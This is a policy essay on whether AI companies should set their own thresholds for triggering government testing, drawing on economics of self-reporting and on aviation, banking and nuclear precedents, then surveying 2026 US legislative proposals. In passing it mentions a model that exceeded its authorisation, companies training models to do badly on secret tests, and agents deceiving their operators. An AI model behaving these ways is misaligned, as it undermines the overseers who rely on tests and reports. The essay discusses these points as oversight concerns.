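### Why some people report themselves

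*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) uses the same comparison to study people who report their own offences. Suppose a factory has spilled a chemical and has a one in ten chance of being inspected. If the fine is $1 million, the owner's expected fine for staying silent is $100,000. The owner loses nothing by confessing if the fine for confessing is $100,000 or slightly less.

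The authority gains because it no longer has to inspect the factories that confess. Factories have the same reason as before to avoid spills, since a spill still costs them about $100,000. But the authority has to keep inspecting the factories that stay silent, or no factory would have a reason to confess.

A month's delay for testing acts like a penalty for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. The government could shorten the delay by testing faster, but only up to a point, because testers need time. Beyond that, it would have to encourage declarations by examining more undeclared models or raising the penalty for failing to declare.

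A company could also declare a lower capability level than its model has reached. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to offences of different seriousness and find that the authority should examine people who report minor offences, though less often than people who report nothing. Suppose a company that declares a model High faces a ten-day test costing $50 million, while one that declares it Critical faces a thirty-day test costing $150 million. A company caught understating its model's level pays $300 million in total, including the cost of any test it has already had.

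If *r* is the cost of what the company declares, the government needs to examine its model with a probability of at least:

(150 − *r*) / (300 − *r*)

The required chance of examination is 50 percent for companies that declare nothing and 40 percent for those that declare High. A company that declares a Critical model as High then pays $50 million for certain, plus a 40 percent chance of another $250 million. Its expected payment is $150 million, the same as if it had declared Critical. The government would therefore have to examine many models that their developers consider safe, which removes part of the saving that made self-set triggers attractive.

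In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know what they have done, and the authority decides what counts as an offence. An AI company could influence both what it knows about its model and what counts as crossing a threshold.

### Writing a higher threshold

A company can avoid declaring that a model has crossed its threshold by setting the threshold above the capabilities of the models it plans to release. It then has no violation to hide. Suppose a company releases four models a year, all above its current threshold, and testing delays each one at a cost of $150 million. Raising the threshold above all four would save the company $600 million a year.

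If the company's models keep improving, one will eventually pass even the higher threshold and trigger a test. But by then the company may have released several dangerous models without one.

The ratchet effect gives companies another reason to write a lenient threshold. Planners often use an enterprise's current performance to set its future targets, so the enterprise must weigh the reward for doing well now against a more demanding target later. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the effect mathematically. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) gives the example of Soviet factories. If a factory met or exceeded its plan, planners raised its target for later years, so the manager had less reason to make an effort.

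For example, a factory with a target of 100 tractors might be able to make 120. If it does, next year's target may rise to 120, which the manager will miss if a machine breaks down, so it is safer to make 101.

An AI company might worry that any strict rule it adopts will become next year's minimum. If it sets a low cyber threshold and copes with frequent tests, a regulator could conclude that every company can do so, or ask the same company for a still lower threshold. A company that expects this will set a higher threshold than it otherwise would. A regulator could promise not to use a company's strictness against it, but the company may doubt that future officials will keep the promise.

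Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested this in an experimental labour market, where workers feared that firms would respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Competition nearly eliminated an otherwise substantial effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Presumably workers worried less about revealing their ability when another employer could bid for it. An AI company cannot similarly choose its national regulator unless it moves its business, so this result gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear on its own.

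A company that keeps a separate document for legal compliance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, could also set higher thresholds in that document and leave the cautious ones in its voluntary framework.

### Testing less

A company can also avoid finding out whether its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a thorough test would reveal a crossing, and that the resulting delay would cost it $150 million. If it only has to declare what it knows, testing has an expected cost of $60 million, plus the price of the test.

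*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains why a duty to disclose can lead companies to gather less information about their products. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good news about its product and withhold bad news. A duty to disclose requires it to publish both, which makes the information less valuable to the company.

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result raises profits by $10 million, and publishing a bad one lowers them by $8 million. If the company may hide bad results, and buyers do not become suspicious, it expects to gain 0.5 × $10 million − $2 million, or $3 million, by testing. If it must publish every result, it expects to lose $1 million by testing, so it does not test.

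In practice buyers will be somewhat suspicious of a silent company, but they cannot tell whether it found something bad or never looked, so silence harms it less than publishing a very bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have but gives them less reason to acquire it.

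They also note that the drawback of mandatory disclosure would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. A law could increase that control by requiring companies to test for every danger named in their frameworks. But required tests tend to be limited. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer. An AI company could likewise run every required test while making little effort to draw out what its model can do.

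*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly environmental review that the Coors Brewing Company carried out at its brewery in Golden, Colorado. Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing harmful and illegal ethanol emissions, and it disclosed this to the state. Based on that disclosure, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that officials would never have known about otherwise.

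Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines can't easily solve this problem. An investigation leaves records that make the regulator more likely to find any remaining violation. Fines that are right for companies that have investigated are therefore too low for companies that have not, because those companies are less likely to get caught.

Suppose a leak causes $1 million in harm. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding it if the company investigates, but only a 10 percent chance if the company doesn't. With a $2 million fine, the expected penalty is $1 million for a company that knows about the leak, which equals the harm, but only $200,000 for a company that never looked. The company that never looked would therefore not spend $300,000 to find and repair the leak, even though this would prevent $1 million in harm.

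They propose higher fines for companies that did not investigate. In this example, a company that never looked would face a $10 million fine, making its expected payment $1 million as well. A regulator often cannot observe how hard a company looked, so it may have to rely on evidence such as how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it and what the company did to correct it.

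The US Environmental Protection Agency has used rewards instead. Under its 1995 audit policy, a company could avoid the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation. To qualify, it had to find the violation through a systematic audit, disclose it within 10 days of discovery, correct it within 60 days and meet several other conditions. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing*, a 2000 evaluation of the policy, concludes that self-policing reduces the cost of inspections but does not eliminate it, because the agency still needs a credible deterrent.

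Waiving a fine would do less for AI companies because declaring that a model has crossed a threshold hurts them mainly by delaying its release. The government could avoid the delay only by dropping the test or allowing the release before the test is finished.

Companies may also find it easier to avoid tests for some dangers than for others. A company that sells a model for programming will want to know how well it finds software flaws, and much of that knowledge is relevant to cyberattacks. The company has less commercial reason to study whether a novice could use the model to make a biological weapon. A testing duty would therefore probably discourage biological tests more than cyber tests.

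### When every model needs a test

These incentives mostly disappear if a model needs a government test whether or not its developer declares a crossing. The company then bears the $150 million cost of delay either way, so declaring adds no cost. A small penalty for false statements would be enough to deter them, and a truthful declaration could save time because testers would know where to look.

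This holds only if a declaration has no other costs. If every model were tested for 10 days and declaring a crossing added 20 more, declaring would still cost $100 million. A company might also hide a crossing to avoid expensive safeguards. But it would have less to gain from setting a high threshold or doing little testing of its own, because the government would test its model anyway.

### Reasons to declare anyway

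The simple model leaves out several pressures that may make companies more honest than it suggests.

Employees make it more likely that the authorities will discover an undeclared threshold crossing. If ten people know that a model has crossed a threshold, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If 50 people know, it is about 92 percent. Employees' decisions are not independent, because they talk to each other and share loyalties, but a large company would still find it hard to keep such a secret.

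SB 53 already gives whistleblowers some protection. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the law bars frontier developers from adopting rules that stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers or violations. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, internal whistleblowers can also sue over retaliation.

Discovery could also damage a company's reputation. Steptoe lists a loss of goodwill among AI users as one risk of breaking the law, and banks, hospitals and governments may refuse to buy from a developer that lied about a dangerous model. If a company expected to lose $200 million in business once a hidden crossing was discovered, the penalty in the earlier example would need to be only $100 million. If it expected to lose $300 million, no penalty would be needed.

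A declaration can even be good publicity. A company that says its model can break into well-protected systems is also telling customers and investors that the model is unusually capable. A reputation for caution can help the company recruit staff and win government contracts. Companies also sometimes accept large commercial costs for the sake of safety, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the general public although its framework did not require this.

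Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure duties can still discourage testing under negligence, where a company pays for harm only if it failed to take proper care, but not under strict liability, where it pays however careful it was. Under strict liability, customers who know they will be fully compensated do not care about the risk, so bad news does not drive them away. The company still cares because it pays for the harm, and it includes the risk in its price.

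This result is less reassuring for AI catastrophes, because most victims would probably not be customers and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The simple disclosure model also leaves out the government's test, which delays a company regardless of what its customers think.

Whistleblowers, reputation and penalties work better against lies than against lenient thresholds or weak tests. An employee can report that managers hid a result, but it is much harder to show that a published threshold is too high or that longer testing would have found a danger. A testing duty would therefore probably do more to encourage lenient thresholds and weak tests than to encourage false declarations.

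Other industries also let firms make classifications that determine how much scrutiny they get. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record in other industries. That record is mixed, and the differences between aviation, banking and nuclear power help explain why.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward. This made the nose tend to rise more in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

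US aircraft manufacturers classify possible failures by how severe their effects would be. A "major" failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. The more severe classes also require more analysis. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

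MCAS originally worked only at high speed, when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the airflow and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty angle sensor could now set it off repeatedly, but Boeing still classified the failure as "major".

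The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had incomplete information. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training said they did not. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result.

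Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. Airlines wanted to avoid new simulator training for their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was needed. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might attract more attention from regulators.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty angle reading activated MCAS, killing all 346 people on board. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money went to airlines and victims' families as compensation, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Even costs this large do not deter people who don't expect an accident or don't think about the risk to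 the company.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move an aircraft's controls without direct input from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates the safety assessment of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The act also gives the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who make certification decisions on its behalf, and protects those employees from pressure by managers.

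Self-classification failed here because the label depended on a doubtful assumption about pilots, and some officials who relied on it did not learn that the system had changed. An AI model can also change after a company has classified it. The company might give the model more tools, let it run longer or remove a limit on what it may do without asking. A rule that required only one determination would not cover these changes.

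The AI case differs from Boeing's in two ways. No airliner can carry passengers without an FAA certificate, so Boeing's classification affected how closely officials examined one system, not whether they examined the aircraft. Under a self-set trigger, a model that its developer classified as below the threshold would face no government test, which makes a wrong classification more serious. Investigators can also usually find out why an aircraft crashed, but they may never learn that a model helped somebody make a weapon.

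### Banks' internal risk models

Banks provide better evidence on the fifth premise because researchers can compare the same banks with and without a legal consequence. A bank must finance part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could choose how to calculate their capital requirement. The standard approach applied a fixed risk weight to corporate loans without an external credit rating. In the internal approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve the bank's models first.

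Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans by 1,603 German banks. Only 45, mostly large ones, chose the internal approach, but they made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to this approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank had some loans for which its estimates affected capital requirements and others for which they did not.

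Many firms also borrowed from more than one of these banks. A firm's loan might already be under the internal approach at one bank while its loan at another was still waiting to move to it. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year. By comparing the two estimates, Behn and colleagues could separate the effect of the rule from differences between borrowers.

Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not, for the same firm in the same year. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Estimates under the internal approach were well below firms' actual default rates. If banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, 76 percent more than they had to hold. The estimates that did not affect capital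 had no similar bias.

The details make an innocent explanation for these results, such as an unexpected recession, unlikely. The bias was largest where banks had most to gain, including at banks short of capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the internal approach, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The bias was stronger where the rules gave banks more discretion, and weaker for the few borrowers with an external credit rating that supervisors could use for comparison.

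The bias appeared mainly in new loans; banks did not simply lower their old estimates when a portfolio moved to the internal approach. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. They do not claim that banks committed fraud.

A regulator watching AI companies for suspicious changes to old results might therefore miss the problem. A company can test its next model using slightly more favorable assumptions at several steps, each of which looks reasonable, without altering a threshold or falsifying a score. Supervisors approved the German banks' models and required annual checks, but this did not prevent the bias.

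The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, later limited how much banks could gain. Its 2017 revisions include an output floor, under which a bank using its own models must report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard approach. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs €5.8 billion in capital instead of €4.8 billion.

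The floor still lets a bank benefit from its own estimates, but the bank gains nothing by pushing them below the limit. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) go further in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* and favour simpler rules, such as leverage ratios, which ignore the banks' risk estimates.

Biased determinations would be harder to detect in AI than in banking. Banks estimate the chance of a fairly common event, so researchers can later check the estimates by counting defaults across thousands of loans. Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI misuse this way, and different companies rarely assess the same model. However, AI companies may be more careful because they announce their most important determinations publicly, and a single declaration attracts far more attention than one entry in a bank's loan records.

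### Changes at nuclear power plants

US nuclear regulation has allowed a form of self-classification for decades. When a plant operator wants to replace a pump, revise a procedure or run an unusual test, it decides under the rule 10 CFR 50.59 whether it needs prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The operator starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must be able to withstand. It needs a licence amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

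- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of a malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
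- depart from a method of evaluation used to establish the plant's design

The operator must write down why a change does not meet any of these criteria. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors work at every operating plant, and the agency periodically examines a sample of the operator's decisions.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed makes some of the criteria more exact. For example, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is generally minimal if it uses no more than 10 percent of the remaining margin below the limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5, the margin is 20, so the operator may add 2 units without approval. Small changes can still add up. Ten changes that each used 10 percent of the remaining margin would use about 13 of the original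 20 units.

The rule has also failed at least once at great expense. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and concluded that most of the new design needed no prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked a small amount of radioactive material, and inspections found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing weaknesses in the company's reasoning during an earlier inspection.

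Self-classification has nevertheless held up better at nuclear plants than at Boeing or the German banks, probably because the operator has less freedom. The government writes the criteria, and the operator compares each change with an analysis that the NRC reviewed when it licensed the plant. The operator also records its reasons in writing, which makes it harder to invent an excuse later. And because it depends on the NRC for its licence, a dishonest decision puts more at risk than the value of one modification.

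A new frontier AI model is more like a new nuclear reactor than a replacement pump, because its developer has no approved safety analysis to compare it with and no established way to calculate how much the risk of an accident has increased. The nuclear rule does not let anyone build a new reactor based only on their own evaluation.

The comparison is closer for updates to a model that the government has already tested. The developer of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, could compare it with GPT-6 Astra, the model it updated, and explain in writing whether the update adds a dangerous capability, exceeds its authorisation more often or weakens a safeguard. The EU's Code of Practice already lets companies skip external evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. But a model's behaviour can change in ways its developer did not expect, so inspectors would need to run some tests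 themselves as well as read the developer's explanation.

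## Triggers set by government and mixed designs

Nuclear plant operators classify changes to their plants using criteria that the government wrote. An AI testing law could similarly have companies apply government criteria to their own models, or it could have the government both write and apply the criteria.

The only federal scheme now operating is the voluntary one that President Trump created with Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. Members of Congress have introduced or outlined several others, and Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals in late November. None of the bills had become law by early December. Any that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

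| | Text | Determination | Evidence | Duty | Deadline | Role of a company's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Classified cyber threshold | NSA director | Classified benchmark | None; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
| **American AI Security Act** | Commerce Department regulations | Follows from the regulations | NSA review and company records | Submit the model; generally follow NSA recommendations | 30 days plus 30; release allowed if the review is late | None |
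| **FRONTIER Act** | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | A count of operations | Assessments by licensed private verifiers | Publish and follow a framework; the largest firms hire verifiers | Ongoing | Part of the framework, but starts no government test |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | For blocking: imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Government can block | Company tests and independent evaluators | Test, publish results and admit evaluators | Routine reviews | Starts no government test |
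| **Senate draft** | "Most advanced" models, not yet defined | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Negotiators disagree about who should test | Design products to prevent catastrophe | Not settled | None reported |
| **Cantwell's principles** | Federal standards | Not settled | Government and private tests | Meet the standards | Continuous testing | None |
| **Amodei's outline** | Thresholds from a qualified agency | Public authorities | Tests by agencies or licensed firms | Match safeguards to capability | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successors | None |
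| **OpenAI's proposal** | Shared limits based on perplexity and other measures | Not settled | Perplexity, evaluations and ability to monitor the model | Show sufficient safeguards before going further | Before passing each limit | Shared standards would replace it |

### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

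A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come much later, so the government could have more than 30 days with the model before then.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not use a company's own threshold, but the company still decides whether the process begins. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

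The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing agency budgets, and that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### Secret tests and secret rules

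The White House was still withholding the framework for these reviews in September, and there are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Public hacking tasks can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspects happened with ExploitBench. A company that knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them. And a benchmark designed by the NSA might reveal which weaknesses in American systems worry the agency most, or what its own hackers can do.

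These reasons do not apply to the whole process. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length at which its rules applied and kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish a description of the hacking abilities that would lead to a review and keep the test questions classified.

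De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. Those figures seem unlikely to help an attacker, and without them Congress cannot tell how many models the government examined.

### Bills that require a review

The American AI Security Act would make NSA reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would define the covered models by regulation, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to submit a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The bill, introduced on 10 November, went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

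The regulations determine which models need a review, so a developer could not avoid one by setting a lenient threshold or testing less. But the NSA would look for abilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and that list might not cover the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, its tendency to exceed its authorisation.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader set of principles on 7 October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously, with "heightened review" for systems that show dangerous capabilities. An aide told Roll Call that weapons tests might need national security experts, while private testers might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators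 (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division of work is sensible, but Cantwell has not yet written a bill or decided on penalties.

### Bills that rely on private verifiers or blocking powers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, gives company-set thresholds the largest role. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verification organisations to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

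This is close to the state laws but adds private verifiers. A model that crossed its developer's threshold would still not go to a government tester, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If Congress made that power broad enough, the official could require every company to have a cyber threshold and reject any that were too high.

As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in some areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the text of the revised bill was not yet available.

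Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. It would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. The figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the word "imminently" makes the standard much harder to meet. A model that helps novices make a pathogen may increase the chance of an attack two years from now, and a government lawyer would struggle to call that imminent.

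Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI criticised the draft for restricting the government's power to block models and for overriding some state laws, according to Common Dreams. The draft would at least let independent evaluators review models routinely. The policy framework behind it would give covered developers six months to hire an evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

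Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

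The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu hopes to pass before January, uses incidents as its trigger. Companies would report them to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order companies to slow down or stop a system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, more than the $5 million a day in the earlier example. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

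A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In June, Amodei argued that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, he suggested "an early outline" of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

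Frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or prepare to release one. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models. Under procedures set out in advance, authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This standard is broader than the one in Anthropic's October draft.

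Separately, the authorities could stop a model's training or deployment if it passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would have a qualified agency, such as CAISSI, set these thresholds, but he gives no values for them. Anthropic's own thresholds would not determine when the government tests its models. InfoCom reports that Amodei also argues that one company abandoning a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. This is a strong reason not to let each company set its own trigger for testing.

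In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the duties would have much force. The blogger argues that a company determined to produce a misleading risk report could probably do so, and that leading laboratories already test their models before release, so a new law would have to specify what happens when the results are bad.

### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

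OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

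log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Developers measure perplexity on text they kept out of the training data.

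OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November post by Pachocki, gives the log-perplexities of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have scored below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

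He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI likewise thinks the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Unlike most capability thresholds, perplexity can serve as a trigger without anyone listing the dangers in advance. A company can also measure it during pre-training, before training the model to follow instructions or use tools. Government testers could therefore get an early warning even if the company had no threshold for the ability that later proved dangerous.

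But perplexity doesn't capture a lot of progress. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. During those years OpenAI began treating its models as High for biology, so a perplexity trigger could easily have missed the change.

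Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for one line of code add up to 10 for each of two companies' models. A company that divides the line into 10 tokens reports 1.0, while one that divides it into 12 reports 0.83. Both models predict the line equally well, but the gap between their scores is twice as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A regulator could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

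PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has similar doubts about comparing scores, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. For now, perplexity would work better as an extra reason to test a model than as a reason to exempt one.

### Weaknesses of government triggers

A government trigger can go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as the model itself. They doubt that a regulator could easily keep revising the criteria. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, as the United States already does in banking and insurance. This would avoid many disputes over whether a model crossed a threshold,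 but a small company with a dangerous model could fall outside the rules.

The NSA can revise a classified benchmark faster than Congress can amend a law, but companies may not know the rule has changed.

Government testers may also lack the knowledge to judge the results. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that case-by-case review would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams. This is a good reason not to treat a completed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to go without tests, since companies have the same problem judging their own models and also have money at stake.

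Officials can use an unclear threshold for political ends. De Mooy lists several discretionary decisions from summer 2026: the order that shut down Anthropic's newest models for nineteen days, a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a list of roughly 100 organisations with early access, chosen by unpublished criteria. These decisions may have been justified, but outsiders had no rule to compare them with. Thresholds published by companies are at least harder for officials to apply only to companies the White House dislikes.

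The last weakness is delay. Company thresholds could bring the first rules sooner, but officials might still take too long over each model.

### Filling the gaps in company thresholds

A mixed design could use company thresholds without relying on them completely. The simplest is a statutory minimum, which sets the weakest threshold a company may use for each danger. The company's own threshold applies only if it is stricter.

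In the earlier example, companies A and B each have a model that can break into 40 of 100 well-protected systems. If the law sets the threshold at 35 systems, A can keep its stricter threshold of 30, but B can no longer use 60, so both models need a test. Such a law would also require Anthropic to adopt a cyber threshold.

B gains nothing by setting its threshold above 35, much as the Basel output floor limits what a bank gains from optimistic estimates. But A can reduce its number of tests by raising its threshold from 30 to 35. Company thresholds would probably move towards the minimum standard, so that standard has to be strict enough to protect the public by itself. The company thresholds would then be useful mainly for covering dangers that officials had not considered.

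Requiring approval for looser thresholds, but not for stricter ones, would stop companies from weakening the trigger later.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares company commitments to an early version of a product that a company releases, tries out and improves. Companies might write fewer experimental commitments if they could not easily withdraw them. A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing only the thresholds that trigger a government test and deciding on proposed changes to them within, say, 60 days. The company could still experiment with the rest of its framework.

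### Finding crossings that companies miss or hide

Requiring companies to give notice under the rule-out standard would address late declarations. The June order already lets developers ask about unfinished models, and a law could require them to. This requirement would not help with dangers the company never suspected.

Someone from outside the company could catch some of those cases. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, in an arrangement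 based on bank supervision.
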